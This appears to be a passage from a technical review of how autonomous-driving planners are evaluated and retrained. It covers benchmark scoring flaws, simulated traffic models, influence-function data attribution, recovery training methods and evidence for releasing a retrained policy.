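A planner's open-loop score can have little to do with how it drives. PDM-Open predicted the human's path best, even though it had no information about other cars, but it drove badly. PDM-Hybrid takes PDM-Closed's plan and uses a network to correct only the part beyond two seconds. nuPlan's controller never uses that part, so the correction doubled the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

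The same experiments include a version of the shortcut problem. When Dauner and colleagues added two seconds of the car's past motion to the inputs of a PDM-Open variant without the centre line, its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score with reacting traffic fell from 51 to 38.

Newer open-loop scores correlate better with closed-loop driving performance. Across eight policies, the PDM score had a correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive driving score. Wang and colleagues also correlated each part of the PDM score with the driving score, and the coefficients were 0.83 for progress, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for collisions.

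NAVSIM's collision check may still be useful despite its correlation coefficient of 0.45. All eight policies scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything, and leaving out SafeDrive would raise the coefficient to about 0.67. With only eight policies, the 0.45 has a rough 95% interval of −0.4 to 0.9, and the 0.90 for the full score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.98.

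The driving scores came from published tables, mostly of single runs, and Wang and colleagues estimate that one policy's score can vary by about five points between runs. The eight policies also had different networks, sensors and training data. The correlation across these policies is therefore some evidence about choosing between designs, but it doesn't show whether NAVSIM would detect the damage if a team removed some recordings and retrained the same design.

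### Scores that improve when the driving gets worse

Closed-loop scores need checking too. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes overrides a policy's steering. They also found that the benchmark's comfort score used limits from nuPlan without converting CARLA's data to match. nuPlan measures motion ten times a second and angles in radians, while CARLA logs twenty times a second and uses degrees. As a result, most seconds of actual driving failed the comfort check, and every second of standing still passed.

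Across eight policies, the correlation between comfort score and time spent stationary was 0.97. UniAD and VAD, which stood still almost half the time, had the two highest comfort scores and the two lowest driving scores. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the code and measured comfort per stretch of road instead of per second, the correlation fell to 0.06. Under the original score, a retrained policy that got stuck more often would have seemed to give a smoother ride.

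Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also found a gap that the test itself creates. The target point on the route was typically 5 metres ahead in the training data for UniAD and VAD, but in the test it was typically 65 metres ahead for UniAD and 17 metres for VAD. After switching off the steering override, the researchers moved the target points back to roughly the training distance. On ten routes, UniAD's driving score rose from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3.

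With both corrections, UniAD scored 37.6 on all 220 routes, compared with its published score of 45.8, and VAD scored 46.2, compared with 42.4. The damage to UniAD is much smaller than the results on ten routes suggested. UniAD already ranked last among the eight policies in the correlation study, so correcting its score would not change the coefficient of 0.90. But if distant target points caused a policy to fail, a team that saw the failure might waste weeks collecting more traffic recordings.

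The driving score has a different weakness, which matters when the training data come from a cautious expert. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) parked two cars beside the road and moved them closer together in 12 steps, from a gap of 3.64 metres to none. They counted gaps of at least 2.30 metres as passable for the tested car, which is 1.84 metres wide, and ran each policy three times at each gap width.

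| Policy | Driving score, passable gaps | Driving score, blocked gaps | Behaviour in 12 runs at blocked gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 75.5 | 52.2 | Hit the parked cars in all 12 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.1 | 40.6 | Stopped in all 12 |
| HiP-AD | 87.7 | 39.2 | Stopped in 11, hit a car in 1 |
| TransFuser v6 | 76.9 | 39.1 | Stopped in all 12 |
| Rule-based expert | 69.9 | 37.8 | Stopped in all 12 |
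| BridgeDrive | 76.0 | 36.1 | Hit the parked cars in all 12 |

SimLingo scored highest at the blocked gaps because it pushed through. A car that stops there completes only part of the route, while one that forces its way past and finishes keeps 60 points if it hits another vehicle once. BridgeDrive also pushed through but scored lowest, so the scoring formula doesn't always favour a collision.

Bulat and colleagues separate two questions that the driving score mixes together: how often the policy attempts a gap, and how often it gets through without contact. They also calculate a decision accuracy, which is the average of two rates:

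$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Pr[\text{clean pass}\mid\text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stop}\mid\text{blocked}]\big).$$

A policy that always stops has a decision accuracy of 0.5, and one that always goes has at most 0.5. Across the test with parked cars and two tests with a left turn across oncoming traffic, the expert's decision accuracy was 0.74 and TransFuser v6's was 0.60. BridgeDrive's was 0.26, although its average driving score of 71.8 was well above TransFuser++'s 59.5.

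The expert was too cautious at the parked cars. It refused every gap narrower than about 3.1 metres, including many it could have driven through. TransFuser v6 had a lower limit of about 2.8 metres, but still refused 8 of its 24 passable runs. With oncoming traffic, the expert and the learned policies were not cautious enough. When the gaps were too short to turn safely, the expert waited in 13 of 29 runs, TransFuser v6 in 6, BridgeDrive in 3 and the other learned policies in none.

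An expert's mistakes can also invalidate a test that uses the expert to decide what is possible. Bulat and colleagues placed a vending machine at the edge of the lane, leaving at least 2.32 metres free. The expert hit it in all 36 runs, as did TransFuser v6, BridgeDrive and SimLingo. Bulat and colleagues say TransFuser v6 and BridgeDrive learned from the expert's driving, though TransFuser v6 learned from LEAD, a modified version of that expert. TransFuser++ learned from PDM-Lite, the expert's original version, but it usually refused to pass the machine and hit it only three times. The shared failure is a reason to suspect the demonstrations, and retraining on a different expert's driving would test that suspicion.

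Three runs per width give only a rough limit. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one run with the same seed, the driving score was sometimes 53.7 and sometimes 32.2. The runs matched exactly until a collision, then diverged.

### Driving from memory of a place

In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested how much of a benchmark score depends on seeing current traffic. They took DrivoR, a policy that plans from camera images, and replaced the images with stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. This information could indicate that a crossing lay ahead, but not whether anyone was currently on it. The policy still received a navigation command and the car's speed, as well as its acceleration on NAVSIM.

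| Test | With cameras | Memory, no cameras | No memory, no cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, PDM score | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| NAVSIM version 2, extended PDM score | 46.7 | 45.0 | 28.3 |
| HUGSIM, closed loop | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine with inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |

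The policy came within three points of the camera version on NAVSIM without seeing any current traffic, partly because the car's initial motion reveals what the human driver was doing. If the recording begins while the driver is braking for a red light, the policy can infer from the deceleration and the remembered crossing that it should keep braking. It also drove cautiously, which avoids many conflicts within a four-second test.

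On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill, the drives are much longer, and other road users deliberately cause trouble. The version with memory scored little more than half as much there as the version with cameras. But closed-loop driving alone was not enough to reveal the effect of the missing cameras. HUGSIM is also closed-loop, and some of its drives lasted almost a minute, but most of its routes are straight, and the two versions differed by only four points.

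These results also weaken the case for using NAVSIM to predict Bench2Drive scores. Adding the camera version of DrivoR to the eight policies in the correlation study would lower the coefficient from 0.90 to 0.58. DrivoR is only one policy, and Löwens and colleagues had to build their own Bench2Drive version of it, which may not be the best possible. Still, the drop shows how much the 0.90 depends on which policies are in the sample.

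A policy may also memorise roads during training, which is different from being given memories during the test. To check for this, Löwens and colleagues retrained the camera version without data from certain places and tested it there. Without Pittsburgh in the training data, its extended PDM score in that city went from 39.0 to 42.7. Without Town11 and Town13, its Bench2Drive score in those towns went from 61.0 to 61.2. Neither result suggests that memorised roads explain the original scores, and the small rises may be due to chance.

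PlanT 2.0, by contrast, lost about half its score when trained without Town13, possibly because its test routes were far longer. Town13 also made up about twice as large a share of PlanT 2.0's training data as the two removed towns did of DrivoR's. A team worried about a missing town should therefore include long test routes there, because a good result on short routes doesn't prove that location is unimportant.

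### Simulated traffic and its own training data

In many closed-loop tests, all the other cars follow IDM, so they stay in their lanes and brake predictably. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) tested five planners against eight kinds of traffic. Some cars followed IDM, some replayed recordings, and some used SMART, a network that imitates human road users. Others used policies trained by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which one policy controls every car in the scene. The researchers made some of these self-play cars aggressive and others cautious by changing the weights in the reward.

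They used 1,000 randomly chosen scenes from Waymo's recordings and 1,000 chosen for difficult interactions. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the planners and five of the traffic types.

| Scenes | Planner | IDM traffic | Self-play traffic | SMART traffic | Aggressive traffic | Cautious traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive | Self-play | 46.7 | 59.5 | 48.5 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
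| Interactive | SMART | 27.7 | 33.3 | 36.2 | 34.9 | 21.5 |
| Interactive | PDM-Closed | 24.0 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| Interactive | IDM | 15.1 | 20.5 | 15.7 | 19.6 | 12.4 |
| Random | PDM-Closed | 63.7 | 66.8 | 60.9 | 66.0 | 57.7 |
| Random | Self-play | 58.8 | 64.0 | 56.5 | 63.0 | 56.8 |
| Random | IDM | 55.2 | 58.9 | 52.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |
| Random | SMART | 47.7 | 48.0 | 46.1 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

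Changing the traffic changed the scores a lot, but within each set of scenes these four planners ranked in the same order against all eight kinds of traffic. The order changed with the scenes. Among these four, the self-play planner was best in interactive scenes and PDM-Closed was best in random ones, where SMART dropped from second place to last. The fifth planner, which combines PDM-Closed and self-play, came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of scenes and traffic.

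The self-play planner did especially well in the kind of traffic it had trained with. In interactive scenes, it scored 12.8 points higher with self-play traffic than with IDM traffic. The other three planners in the table gained only 5 to 6 points from the same change, so self-play traffic is easier for all four, and roughly 7 points of the self-play planner's gain are probably due to familiarity. Its collision rate was close to zero with self-play traffic but about ten times as high with IDM traffic, and more training did not steadily reduce it. Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that more self-play alone doesn't prepare a planner for unfamiliar drivers. Their simulator has no traffic lights or stop signs yet, so the scores cover only part of driving.

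More realistic traffic can also change the measured gap between two planners. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM traffic in nuPlan with road users controlled by a learned model. On one set of test scenes, the score of Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, rose from 83.2 to 88.5, while the IDM planner's fell from 72.4 to 70.8. The gap grew from about 11 to 18 points, although neither planner had changed. The recorded human driving scored 75.9 with IDM traffic and 94.3 with the learned traffic, presumably because IDM cars don't make room the way the real drivers did. The learned traffic therefore looks like the fairer test.

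But learned traffic has its own training data. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes nuPlan tests for which earlier researchers had to retrain SMART on nuPlan recordings. If the traffic and the policy learn from the same recordings, they can share the same gap. The earlier example had 17 cut-ins in a million frames, or about 28 hours of driving. Traffic that reproduced this frequency would produce one or two cut-ins in 1,000 nine-second test scenes. If someone then deleted the cut-ins and retrained both the policy and the traffic, the policy would lose the ability to handle cut-ins and the test would stop checking for it, so the collision rate might even improve.

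When a team compares an old policy with a new one, it can keep the traffic model fixed so that it doesn't mistake easier traffic for a better policy. If it has to update the traffic model too, it should run both policies with both versions to separate the two effects. Rule-based and deliberately aggressive cars are useful additions because their behaviour doesn't come from the recordings used to train the policy.

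### Matching the test to the suspected gap

Each test below needs several training seeds, as well as repeated drives if the simulator is not deterministic.

| Suspected gap | Test that would expose it | Result that points to the gap | Check before blaming the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing situation | Pairs of closed-loop routes with the same place and traffic, one of which contains the situation | Failures rise on the changed routes only | Show that a safe response exists, by calculation or with a rule-based driver |
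| Missing town | Retrain without a town that the data do cover, then drive long closed-loop routes there | The score falls in that town much more than elsewhere | Compare with removing the same amount of driving at random |
| Uniform traffic | The same scenes with rule-based, recorded, learned, aggressive and cautious traffic | Collisions rise against unfamiliar traffic by more than they do for other planners | Keep each traffic model fixed when the policy changes |
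| Cautious expert | Gaps that narrow step by step, from clearly passable to blocked, in space and in oncoming traffic | The policy refuses gaps it could pass, or hits things because it never practised the manoeuvre | Count attempts and contacts separately, then retrain on a bolder expert's driving |

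## Finding which data caused a change and making the policy depend on it less

A retrained policy can improve overall and still get worse in some situations. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, fine-tuned a deployed policy on recordings of moments when the human driver took over. In 587 simulated drives, successes rose from 416 to 442. But the policy passed five fewer of the 245 drives with a cut-in, and one fewer of the 49 in which it had to get around an obstacle despite oncoming traffic. Losses this small may be chance, but if a team sees a larger one that persists across seeds, it knows which situation to investigate first.

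### From a regression to a suspect batch

The next step is to count how often that situation occurs in the old and new training sets and calculate its share of each, since adding recordings of other situations can lower the share without changing the count.

Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, automated this kind of count. They converted half-second snapshots of nuPlan driving into graphs of lanes, crossings and vehicles, then searched the graphs for nine patterns, such as entering a roundabout or following another vehicle. Let $c(s)$ be the number of training snapshots with the same combination of patterns as scene $s$, and $n$ the number considered sufficient. The competence score is

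$$\text{Competence}(s) = \frac{\min(n, c(s))}{n}\,\big(1-\text{Complexity}(s)\big).$$

Complexity lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of traffic. The Singapore data contain 287 snapshots on roundabouts, or less than two and a half minutes of driving. If all of them had the same combination of patterns, $n$ were 2,000 and the complexity were 0.3, the competence score would be (287/2,000) × (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.10.

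Braat and colleagues trained a planner on the Singapore data and tested it in Boston. The planner tended to make smaller errors where competence was higher, but the relationship was weak. Correlations between competence and four open-loop error measures ranged from −0.087 to −0.103 (p < 0.01), so competence accounted for only about 1% of the variation in error. An unfamiliar scene can be easy. In one with low competence, the planner correctly predicted that the car would stay put behind a stationary vehicle. The study did not measure collisions.

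The choice of patterns is a bigger limitation for diagnosis. The patterns describe still scenes, so none of them represents a cut-in. They also don't record which side of the road traffic uses, which differs between Singapore and Boston. A team could delete every cut-in from the data and see almost no change in coverage. Counting patterns is easy to do and to interpret, but it finds gaps only in the categories someone has defined.

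To test a suspicion, the team can put the suspected data back and retrain. Suppose an update removed a batch of cut-ins, relabelled some junctions and added motorway driving. Averaged over several seeds, the collision rate in cut-in tests was 10% before the update and 50% after it. It is 14% if the team restores the cut-in batch, and 48% if it restores an equally large random selection of old recordings instead. Restoring the batch then undoes

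$$\frac{48-14}{50-10} = 85\%$$

of the rise. The team should also make the same deletion in the old dataset, without the other edits. If that does much less harm, the edits interact, and no single batch is to blame.

### Influence functions

Each version of the data needs several training runs, so a team can't test every batch this way, let alone every recording. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining the model, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains.

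Suppose training has found weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss $L$ over $n$ examples. If one example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\epsilon$, the minimum moves to $\theta_\epsilon$, where the gradient is again zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell(z;\theta_\epsilon) = 0.$$

Differentiating at $\epsilon = 0$ shows that the weights move at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Removing the example corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$. For any smooth measure $f$ of the policy's behaviour, such as its loss on a test scene, this gives

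$$f(\theta_{\text{without } z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\hat\theta).$$

If $f$ is a loss and the result is positive, removing the example should make the policy worse. *TUCO* (2026), which uses the method to select simulated demonstrations for robots, requires a twice-differentiable loss and an invertible Hessian. Large networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, and their Hessians are too big to compute, so practical methods use approximations.

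The estimate is also less reliable for large deletions. Suppose a policy always brakes with the same strength $b$ and is trained with the loss $\frac12(b-a)^2$, so that the best $b$ is the average of the recorded actions $a$. If a team removes a fraction $p$ of the examples, all with the same action $a$, the formula predicts a change of $p(b-a)$, but the true change is $\frac{p}{1-p}(b-a)$. The two nearly agree when $p$ is 1%, but when $p$ is 50%, the true change is twice the estimate. The error can be much larger for a neural network. If two batches teach the same skill, adding their separate estimates can also badly understate the harm from removing both.

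### Influence on closed-loop results

Influence on the imitation loss is easy to calculate but can be misleading about crashes. A collision count has no useful gradient, and changing the policy also changes the situations it meets. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, addressed this problem for robots that learn tasks from demonstrations. They let the policy act, record every action it takes, and calculate how each demonstration influenced the probability of that action. They count the influence as positive if the run succeeded and negative if it failed:

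$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\frac{R(\tau)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\xi$ is a demonstration, $\tau$ a test run of $T$ steps, and $R(\tau)$ is 1 for success and −1 for failure. $\Psi_a$ is how much the log-probability of an action the policy took changes when a recorded action is given more weight. A demonstration that made the actions in failed runs more likely therefore tends to get a low score. Agia and colleagues used this score to select less than a third of the demonstrations, and with those they reached state-of-the-art results on a simulated benchmark. They found similar gains on real robots.

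Driving policies fail less often, which makes the estimate noisier. If a policy crashes in 2 of 200 test drives, all the method's information about crashes comes from those two. The estimate is also a slope at the current weights. Block and colleagues found that a simulated walker's reward jumped between neighbouring weights, and where that happens, a slope predicts the effect of retraining poorly.

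Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PAD*, applied influence functions to driving planners. They trained a planner on real NAVSIM scenes, scored it on separate calibration scenes, and used the results to assign a value to each synthetic scene $i$:

$$\psi_i = \sum_j A_j\,g_{ij}.$$

The term $g_{ij}$ is the predicted reduction in imitation loss on calibration scene $j$ if synthetic scene $i$ joins the training data. $A_j$ is the planner's score on scene $j$ relative to its average, in standard deviations. They then retrained the planner with the top quarter of the synthetic pool. These are the extended PDM scores for DiffusionDrive:

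| Training data | Ordinary test scenes | Difficult test scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Real scenes only | 84.8 | 27.9 |
| plus a random quarter of the pool | 85.7 | 29.2 |
| plus the whole pool | 85.5 | 31.3 |
| plus 100,000 scenes chosen by AutoScale | 85.9 | 33.5 |
| plus the quarter with the highest values | 88.3 | 32.9 |

The selected quarter gave the best score on ordinary scenes. Compared with using real scenes only, it raised the planner's progress subscore from 87.6 to 96.6, but its collision subscore only from 98.2 to 98.3. The random quarter raised progress just as much, and the selected quarter did better than it mainly on comfort and staying on the road.

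Xu and colleagues also removed groups of scenes and retrained, and they report that the values predicted the direction of the effect. Rankings of the same pool varied greatly between planners, so a team has to recalculate the values when it changes the planner's design.

The weights $A_j$ make this version unsuitable for diagnosing failures. $A_j$ is negative in a calibration scene where the planner did badly, so a synthetic scene gets a lower score if it would bring the planner closer to the human's path there. A team looking for data that would fix a failure should calculate the influence on the failed scenes directly. In either case, influence scores can only produce a shortlist, which the team still has to test by restoring the batch and retraining.

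### Less sensitive or just better on average

Once a team has found the cause, it can restore the data, but the next update may remove something else. Several training methods promise policies that depend less on exactly what the recordings contain. To check such a claim, the team has to train both the old method and the new one on the original data $D$ and on an edited set $D'$. If $S$ is the average score, the reduction in sensitivity is

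$$G = \big[S_{\text{old}}(D)-S_{\text{old}}(D')\big] - \big[S_{\text{new}}(D)-S_{\text{new}}(D')\big].$$

If an edit lowers the old method's score from 80 to 70 and the new method's from 90 to 80, the new method is better but equally sensitive to the edit, and $G$ is 0.

This comparison needs many runs because it has four averages instead of two. Detecting an effect of a given size takes twice as many runs for each average and four times as many in total. With a policy that varies as much as ResWorld, detecting a 2-point reduction in sensitivity takes about 11 runs for each of the four combinations. Most studies of these methods measured only whether the average improved.

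### Practising recovery

In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen and colleagues used an easy remedy for drift, perturbing the car's position during training and supplying a path back. On-policy training is a more thorough remedy, in which the policy drives in a simulator and learns from the situations it gets into.

*Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini et al., 2021) compared these methods using 100 hours of real driving. Its simulator replays a recording and shifts the scene to match the car's new position. The policy drives for 20 steps, and training then penalises its distance from the human's path over the next 12. Because the simulator is differentiable, training can calculate how an early action affected later errors. Multi-step prediction also lets the policy drive, but does not account for this effect.

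The table gives events per 1,000 miles as the mean and standard deviation over three runs. An intervention is a collision or a sideways deviation of more than two metres.

| Training method | Interventions | Front collisions | Rear collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3,091 ± 601 | 79 ± 23 | 997 ± 74 |
| With perturbations | 567 ± 128 | 16 ± 2 | 411 ± 146 |
| With perturbations and past motion as input | 843 ± 6 | 14 ± 4 | 678 ± 11 |
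| Multi-step prediction | 341 ± 39 | 18 ± 6 | 125 ± 14 |
| Urban Driver | 260 ± 9 | 15 ± 7 | 101 ± 13 |

Perturbations alone removed more than 80% of the interventions. The further drop from 567 to 260 came entirely from fewer rear collisions. In this simulator the car behind replays its recorded movements and can't brake, so some of those collisions would not happen on a real road. The simulator is also accurate only near the recorded path. Training Urban Driver took 30 hours on 32 GPUs.

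Three runs are too few to tell whether the smaller spread between runs means that on-policy training makes a policy more stable. The policy with perturbations and past motion had the smallest spread, but over three times as many interventions as Urban Driver. Scheel and colleagues found that Urban Driver's results improved and then levelled off as they added training data, but they did not report the same curve for behaviour cloning, so it is unknown whether their method reduced sensitivity to data. Perturbations should make a policy less dependent on recordings in which a driver happens to wander and steer back, but they can't make up for missing recordings of cut-ins.

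### DAgger and the policy's own failures

DAgger, which Chen and colleagues also used, gets its corrections from the expert instead of a recorded path. After each round of driving and labelling, the team retrains the policy on all the data collected so far. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on the states from all $N$ rounds, and let $u$ again limit the harm from one wrong action. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies satisfies

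$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + \text{constant}.$$

If $u$ and $\varepsilon_N$ stay the same, doubling the length of the drive doubles the part of this bound that grows with length, whereas it quadruples the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound for behaviour cloning. But $\varepsilon_N$ can remain large if the expert reacts to something that isn't in the policy's input. And if no car cuts in while the policy drives, DAgger won't collect any cut-ins. Scheel and colleagues claim the same kind of guarantee for Urban Driver, but once the car has drifted away from the recorded path, that path is only a substitute for an expert's answer.

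DAgger also requires an expert who can label any state. Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Learning on Failures*, avoid this by checking plans against rules. Their planner chooses from a set of candidate paths. When it fails in a replayed scenario, they save the states from that scenario and work out which candidates would have been valid, for example because they stay on the road and hit nothing. Training then raises the total probability of the valid paths:

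$$\ell_{\text{valid}} = -\log\sum_{\tau\ \text{valid}}P(\tau).$$

On Bench2Drive's 220 routes, the planner had a driving score of 59.96 when trained by imitation alone. Adding the new loss on the expert's recordings gave 60.01, while applying it to the planner's own failures gave 77.30, so the improvement depended on the states in which the planner had failed. All three versions used the same recordings, so these results don't show that the planner became less sensitive to them.

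### Takeovers by human drivers

Takeovers provide corrections from real roads, but drivers often intervene late, and sometimes when nothing is wrong. A policy that imitates the recording can therefore learn to react late too. Ren and colleagues tried to correct for this with 11,162 recorded takeovers:

1. They moved the driver's correction earlier by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, in five steps, and created random variations of the policy's own 32 plans.
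2. They trained a scoring network to rank all of these paths, using normal driving as good examples and the moments before a takeover as bad ones.
3. In the six seconds before a takeover, they replaced the recorded path if another path scored clearly higher.
4. They fine-tuned only the planning part of the policy on the result.

The method raised the success rate from 70.9% to 81.6%, compared with 75.3% for imitating the recordings directly. It needs no extra manual labelling. The tests used other recorded takeovers, rebuilt as simulations in which the surrounding traffic repeated its recorded movements.

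More augmentation did not always help. The success rate was 73.2% with no random variations, 81.5% with three variations of each plan, and 78.6% with five. The drop from three to five is 17 of 594 drives, or about 1.2 standard errors if the two results were independent, so it could be chance. Replacing the recorded path whenever an alternative scored even slightly higher also did worse than replacing it more selectively (79.4% against 81.4%).

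Ren and colleagues did not repeat the process with a different set of takeovers, so its sensitivity to data is unknown. The range from 73% to 81% suggests the result depends a good deal on how the team prepares the training paths.

### Giving failed scenes more weight

In *CW-ERM*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used closed-loop failures to choose which training scenes to repeat, without changing the training paths. They trained a policy by behaviour cloning, ran it through its training scenes in a simulator, and recorded which ones it failed. They then trained a new policy on a dataset that repeated each failed scene up to 50 times. This takes two training runs and one pass through the simulator, which is much simpler than letting the policy drive throughout training.

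With front collisions as the criterion, the number of front collisions in the test fell from 14 to 9. Two equally good policies that shared 23 collisions at random would produce a split at least that uneven about 40% of the time. Rear collisions increased in four of the six versions they tried. Perturbations had a much larger effect, reducing front collisions from 67 to 14. (The results table appears to swap the labels of these two baselines, but the text identifies the perturbed one as the better.)

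Reweighting could make a policy more sensitive to its data, though Kumar and colleagues didn't test this. If a team repeats 500 cut-in frames 20 times in a set of a million, their share rises from 0.05% to about 1%, and any labelling error in those frames also gets about 20 times the weight. The list of failed scenes may also change with the seed, as it did for the Pluto planner.

### Ensembles that plan for the worst case

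Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, developed Robust Imitative Planning (RIP), the second agent in the iPrism experiment. It trains several models on different random resamples of the recordings. Each model $q_k$ estimates how likely an expert would be to follow path $y$ given observation $x$, and RIP chooses

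$$y^* = \arg\max_y\ \min_k\ \log q_k(y\mid x).$$

Suppose three models give log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −7 for swerving, and all give −4 for slowing down. Swerving has the better average, but RIP slows down because, under one of the models, the expert would be very unlikely to swerve.

Filos and colleagues trained on a CARLA town without roundabouts and then tested on roundabouts. RIP, which uses several models and plans for the worst case among them, succeeded in 42% of drives, compared with 20% for a similar planner with a single model. Averaging the models instead gave 38%, so most of the benefit came from having several. The test had only five routes, with ten attempts each. They also examined 50 crashes and found that disagreement between the models four seconds earlier was a useful warning. A variant of RIP prompts the driver for help when disagreement is high and learns from the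 response, though this can overwrite what it learned before.

Training several models, each on a different resample of the data, gives a rough indication of how much a plan depends on particular recordings. A random resample with replacement omits any given recording about 37% of the time. If a skill depends on one recording, there is a 90% chance that at least one of five models never saw it, and the models may then disagree. This requires resampling whole recordings, because a resample of single frames would nearly always include some frames from the relevant recording. If the original data contains no cut-ins, none of the models has seen one, and they may agree on a dangerous plan.

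The roundabout result doesn't measure how sensitive the planners are to their training data, because neither was also trained with roundabouts for comparison. RIP crashed many times in the iPrism scenarios, so it doesn't protect against unfamiliar events in general. It also takes more computation, because every model has to evaluate every plan.

### Combining a learned planner with rules

Patrikar, Veer and colleagues (2024), in *RuleFuser*, came closest to measuring sensitivity directly. RuleFuser combines a learned planner with a rule-based one and relies more on the rules in unfamiliar scenes. The rules give each candidate path $k$ a probability $p_k$, which counts as $N_{\text{prior}}\,p_k$ imaginary observations. The network estimates how much evidence $n_k$ the training data provide for the same path. The final probability is

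$$\bar q_k = \frac{N_{\text{prior}}\,p_k + n_k}{N_{\text{prior}} + \sum_j n_j}.$$

Suppose the rules assign a 90% probability to braking rather than continuing, with $N_{\text{prior}} = 100$, while the network assigns braking only 20%. In a familiar scene with 1,000 units of evidence, the combined probability of braking is (90 + 200)/1,100 = 26%. In an unfamiliar scene with only 10 units, it is (90 + 2)/110 = 84%.

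Patrikar and colleagues trained the planners in Boston or Singapore and tested them in both cities. For comparison, they used an imitation planner with the same network but no rules. The table shows a safety score based on collisions and leaving the road, where lower is better:

| Test city | Planner | Trained in the same city | Trained in the other city | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Imitation | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
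| Singapore | RuleFuser | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Boston | Imitation | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Boston | RuleFuser | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.10 |

Changing the training city made much less difference to RuleFuser in Singapore and about half as much in Boston. The rules helped less in Boston, where the rule-based planner alone scored 0.76, compared with 0.25 in Singapore. The planner assumed that other vehicles would keep a constant velocity, which led to rear-end collisions when it moved off too slowly. The network's total evidence, which falls when data is unfamiliar, also dropped more in Singapore. It fell by about two thirds there after training in Boston, but by only a fifth in Boston after training in Singapore.

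RuleFuser was less sensitive but imitated human driving less accurately. When both planners had trained in Singapore, RuleFuser's average distance from the human's path there was 0.80 metres, compared with 0.44 for the imitation planner. Patrikar and colleagues tested three-second plans against recorded traffic and left closed-loop tests for later. The table gives one result per combination and does not report the spread between seeds.

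Replacing one city with another changes the data far more than a routine update, so these results don't show how RuleFuser would respond if someone deleted 17 cut-ins from its training data. Its network might still classify the scene as familiar, because a motorway just before a cut-in looks like any other. The rules might not help in time either, since a planner that assumes constant velocity doesn't predict that the car in the next lane will cut in.

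## Deciding whether a retrained policy may be released

Retraining produces a policy that nobody has yet observed driving. Discarding all the test results and road miles from earlier versions would be wasteful, but much of that evidence describes how the old policies drove.

### What evidence from the old version is still worth

The crash rate per mile is a sum over situations:

$$\lambda = \sum_s e_s\,p_s$$

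Here $e_s$ is how often per mile the car meets situation $s$, and $p_s$ is the probability that it crashes when it does. The team can still use the old fleet's records of $e_s$, which depends mostly on the roads, but has to measure $p_s$ again because it depends on the policy's weights.

de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, call the first factor exposure. It isn't wholly independent of the policy. A car that leaves larger gaps invites more cut-ins, so a marked change in driving style changes $e_s$ too.

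| Evidence from the old version | After retraining |
|---|---|
| How often each situation occurs on the fleet's roads | Still counts unless the driving style or the roads change |
| Proof that a safe response exists in a test scenario | Still counts |
| Tests of brakes, sensors and computers | Still count if the hardware and its software stay the same |
| Spread between training seeds | A planning estimate, which the team should check on the new data |
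| Collisions in simulation | A baseline only; the new policy has to drive the same scenarios |
| Miles driven and crashes on the road | A baseline only |
| Risk metrics computed with the old planner | Comparable only with values from that same planner |

Even the old test scenarios may need revising. De Gelder and colleagues note that a scenario description can omit the colour of the car ahead only if the system's response does not depend on it. Retraining can give a policy a new shortcut, so a detail that was irrelevant to the old version may matter to the new one.

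Replaying recorded drives through the old and retrained policies shows where their plans differ. In situations where the plans are nearly identical, the old policy's results are more informative about the retrained one, but small differences can still grow once the retrained policy is driving.

### Why road miles cannot settle the question

Suppose crashes happen independently at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

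$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

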